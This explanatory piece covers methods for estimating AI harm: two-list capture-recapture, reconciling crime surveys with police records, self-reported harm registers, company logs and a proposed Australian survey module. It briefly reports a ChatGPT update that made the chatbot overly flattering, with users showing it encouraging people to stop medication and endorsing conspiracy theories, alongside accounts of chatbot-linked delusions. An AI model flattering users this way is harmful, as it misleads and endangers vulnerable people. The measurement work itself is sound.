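Suppose list A holds 300 cases of a harm, list B holds 200, and 60 cases appear on both. List A therefore contains 60 of the 200 cases on list B, or 30%. If list B is a fair sample of all cases, list A should contain 30% of those too:

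300 ÷ 0.30 = 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000

Together the lists contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different cases, which leaves an estimated 560 on neither list. Chance alone could put the total, estimated at 1,000, anywhere from roughly 800 to 1,200.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases break this assumption because they draw on much of the same press coverage. A famous case is likely to be on both lists and an obscure one on neither. In this invented example the true total is 2,500:

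| | All cases | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported | 100 | 60 | 80 | 48 |
| Barely reported | 2,400 | 240 | 120 | 12 |
| Total | 2,500 | 300 | 200 | 60 |

The totals are the same as before, so the method again gives 1,000, less than half the true number. The famous cases make up most of the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the correct answers, 100 and 2,400. Researchers could therefore group cases by how much coverage they received, though real cases won't fall into such clear groups.

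No way of grouping the cases can account for those that had no chance of appearing on either list. If both databases include only cases from published stories, even a perfect calculation estimates only the number of published cases, which might be 2,500 out of 50,000 frauds.

Poor matching causes the opposite error. If the researchers failed to recognise 20 of the 60 shared cases, perhaps because one database named the victim and the other named only the town, they would count 40 and estimate a total of 1,500.

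A list from outside the press would be better, and a survey can provide one. Suppose a fraud helpline has records of 6,000 victims, and 15 of the 100 victims in a survey say they called it. About 15% of victims then seem to call the helpline, which implies a total of 6,000 ÷ 0.15 = 40,000. With only 100 victims in the survey, the plausible range runs from about 26,000 to 65,000. Survey respondents who falsely report being victims would push the estimate up, because they are unlikely to have called. This approach would not work for a database that records one case in 1,250, because a survey would need more than a thousand victims to expect to find even one who was in it.

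### Reconciling two series that disagree

American statisticians have long had to explain why their crime survey and police records differ, and Remrey and Tinney's comparison of the two for 2015 to 2024 is a good model for doing the same with AI harm. They leave out simple assault and show separately the crimes that victims said the police knew about, but the 2024 rates still differ, at 5.3 per 1,000 in the survey and 3.7 in police records.

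The remaining gap is partly due to the different denominators. The survey rate is per 1,000 people aged 12 or over (about 286 million people), while the police rate is per 1,000 residents of any age (about 340 million). Dividing the police count by the smaller population raises the police rate from 3.7 to about 4.4 (3.7 × 340 ÷ 286). The last column of the table shows the same rough conversion for every year.

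| Year | Survey: police knew, per 1,000 aged 12+ (95% confidence interval) | Police records, per 1,000 residents | Police records, per 1,000 aged 12+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.7 (2.8–4.7) | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 2016 | 3.5 (2.8–4.2) | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 2017 | 3.8 (3.0–4.5) | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 2018 | 4.3 (3.4–5.2) | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 3.4 (2.6–4.1) | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 2020 | 2.8 (2.3–3.2) | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 2021 | 2.9 (2.5–3.3) | 3.8 | 4.5 |
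| 2022 | 4.7 (4.0–5.4) | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 2023 | 4.4 (3.6–5.2) | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 (4.1–6.6) | 3.7 | 4.4 |

After the conversion, the police figure falls within the survey's margin of error in six of the ten years and only slightly above it in 2016 and 2019. The two sources disagree seriously in 2020 and 2021. Only the police count homicides and robberies of shops, but that can't explain the disagreement, because they count them every year.

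Something else must have changed in those two years. The pandemic disrupted the survey's home interviews in 2020, and police agencies moved to a new national reporting system in 2021. The survey figure dropped and then recovered while the police figure hardly moved, so the more likely explanation is that the survey missed crimes in 2020 and 2021. If so, part of the steep rise in the survey's violent crime rate in 2022 was a return to normal. But the police could instead have recorded an unusually large share of the crimes they knew about in those two years.

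Survey and police rates of property crime use different denominators, which can make it look as if the police failed to record many crimes they knew about. In 2024, victims said the police knew of 29.8 property crimes per 1,000 households, while the police recorded 17.9 per 1,000 residents. An American household has about 2.5 people, so the survey figure is only about 12 per 1,000 people, lower than the police figure. Shoplifting and other thefts from businesses, which the survey leaves out, probably account for much of the difference. The two sources agree better on trends than on levels. Between 2015 and 2024, the survey's rate of property crime known to the police fell by 22%, and the police rate fell by 28%.

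To compare a survey of AI harm with an incident database, researchers would restrict both to the same harm, country and year, count either victims or incidents in both, and keep only the survey cases that had reached the press. That last step is possible only if the survey asked victims whom they had told. If the two sources still disagreed, the researchers would look for the years or groups with the largest gap.

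### Self-selected reports and company logs

Some organisations collect reports of AI harm directly from the public, without relying on journalists. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected accounts of mental health harm through a form on its website from August 2025 to February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts (55%) described delusions. Four described a suicide.

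People chose to write to this particular group, so the 55% doesn't mean that delusions make up half of the mental health harm from chatbots. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as an early warning, not an estimate of prevalence. In most accounts that included a date, the harm began between April and September 2025, soon after OpenAI admitted that an update had made ChatGPT too flattering. The update may have contributed, but the form opened in August, so recent cases would have been common anyway.

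The accounts are more useful for designing questions. Reports from other people mentioned a loss of insight more often than first-hand reports did, by 38 percentage points. Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a cosmic truth to him won't report that it has made him deluded. A survey may therefore need to ask respondents about people close to them, despite the risk of counting one person several times.

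Digital Rights Watch's *AI Harms Register* (2026) invites Australians to describe harm from AI tools and states that their accounts will help the group campaign for more protection. Such a register may turn up cases that no journalist has found. But the number of entries will depend heavily on how widely the group publicises the form, so the count can't show how common the harms are.

Voluntary reports are more informative when analysts know how many to expect. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the US vaccine reporting system as a model. Anyone can report an illness after a vaccination, and officials investigate if an illness is reported more often than its normal rate would predict. Applying this test to chatbots and delusions would require the number of users and the normal rate of delusions. If one person in 10,000 develops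 delusions each year for reasons unrelated to AI, 90,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users would do so, and many of them would have talked to the chatbot about their beliefs.

Company logs show the number of conversations, which databases and registers lack. Anthropic uses a system called Clio to group conversations with its chatbot and find unanticipated uses. But companies decide which results to publish, and logs and tests can miss problems that users notice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew the flattering update about a week after release, once users had posted examples of ChatGPT encouraging people to stop taking medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. Dai and colleagues point out that complaints on social media reveal only the problems that spread widely there.

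### A module in an existing survey

A country could start to combine these sources using a survey it already runs. For example, the Australian Institute of Criminology runs the yearly Australian Cybercrime Survey, which 10,335 adult internet users answered in July and August 2024. Of these, 6,292 also answered extra questions about AI. *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes* (Voce, Voce and Morgan, 2026) reports that 49.7% of this group were worried about falling victim to a crime involving AI, and 18.7% thought it likely to happen within 12 months.

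These questions measure what people fear. The most common specific worry was that someone would use AI to track the location of the respondent or someone they knew (45.5%), but the survey didn't ask whether this had happened. The people who fear harm may also differ from those who experience it, since respondents who used more than three AI apps were less worried than those who used fewer.

The 18 misuses of AI in the questionnaire would be a good starting point for questions about events. A module could turn three of them into acts and leave out any mention of AI:

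> In the past 12 months, has anyone:
>
> 1. Pretended to be you to get money or information from people you know?
> 2. Threatened to share a real or fake picture, video or recording of you unless you did what they wanted?
> 3. Tracked where you were without your permission?
>
> For each yes, what happened, and in which month? How did you find out? Who have you told: family or friends, a bank, the police, an online platform, a journalist, someone else, or nobody?

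The module should come before the questions about worry, which mention AI and might influence the answers. If all 10,335 people took part and a harm affected 1% of them, there would be about 103 victims and a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, before allowing for weighting. With 6,292 people, there would be about 63 victims. The true uncertainty is larger because the institute fills quotas from commercial panels instead of drawing a random sample. Giving the same module to a random sample of 2,000 people would yield too few victims to check a 1% harm, but it could still show whether panel members say yes more often than randomly sampled people to common experiences and to an impossible one.

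Survey analysts and database editors would then need a shared classification. Mengesha and colleagues' template for a monitoring question is a useful start, because it specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. For example, the question might be "Among adult internet users in Australia who received a phone call, how many lost money to a scam that used a cloned voice in 2027?" Both teams would record the month when the harm occurred, not when the news story appeared, along with the number of victims, the severity of the harm and the evidence that AI was involved.

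Even trained coders will disagree about some cases. Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team classified the same 150 incidents, and their agreement on the type of harm was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is below 0.80, the usual threshold for firm conclusions. Both Australian teams should therefore classify the same mix of survey reports and database entries, and publish how often they agree. If they disagree more about one source than the other, the coverage ratio will be unreliable.

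The last part of the design follows up reported cases in both directions. If a victim had reported the case to a bank, the police or a platform, interviewers would ask for permission to check the record. If 40% of 103 victims had reported and 60% of those agreed, there would be only about 25 records to check, so the institute would need to combine records from several years. The records could confirm dates and losses, and sometimes whether a voice or an image was synthetic.

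Researchers would also invite victims of incidents in the databases to take the survey, much as the Census Bureau once interviewed victims from police files. If only half mentioned the known incident, the questionnaire would need revision. A call from a stranger could distress someone depicted in a deepfake that had been in the news, so invitations should go through a lawyer or support group. One team would hold the names and another would hold the answers. The Human Line Project took a similar precaution when it removed identifying details from its accounts before giving them to Morrin and colleagues.

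Each year the institute could publish one table showing the survey estimate, the number of cases that victims said they had reported, and the counts from banks, police and databases, with margins of error. If the database count doubled while the survey estimate stayed level, victims' answers about whom they had told would help show whether more of them had gone to the press.
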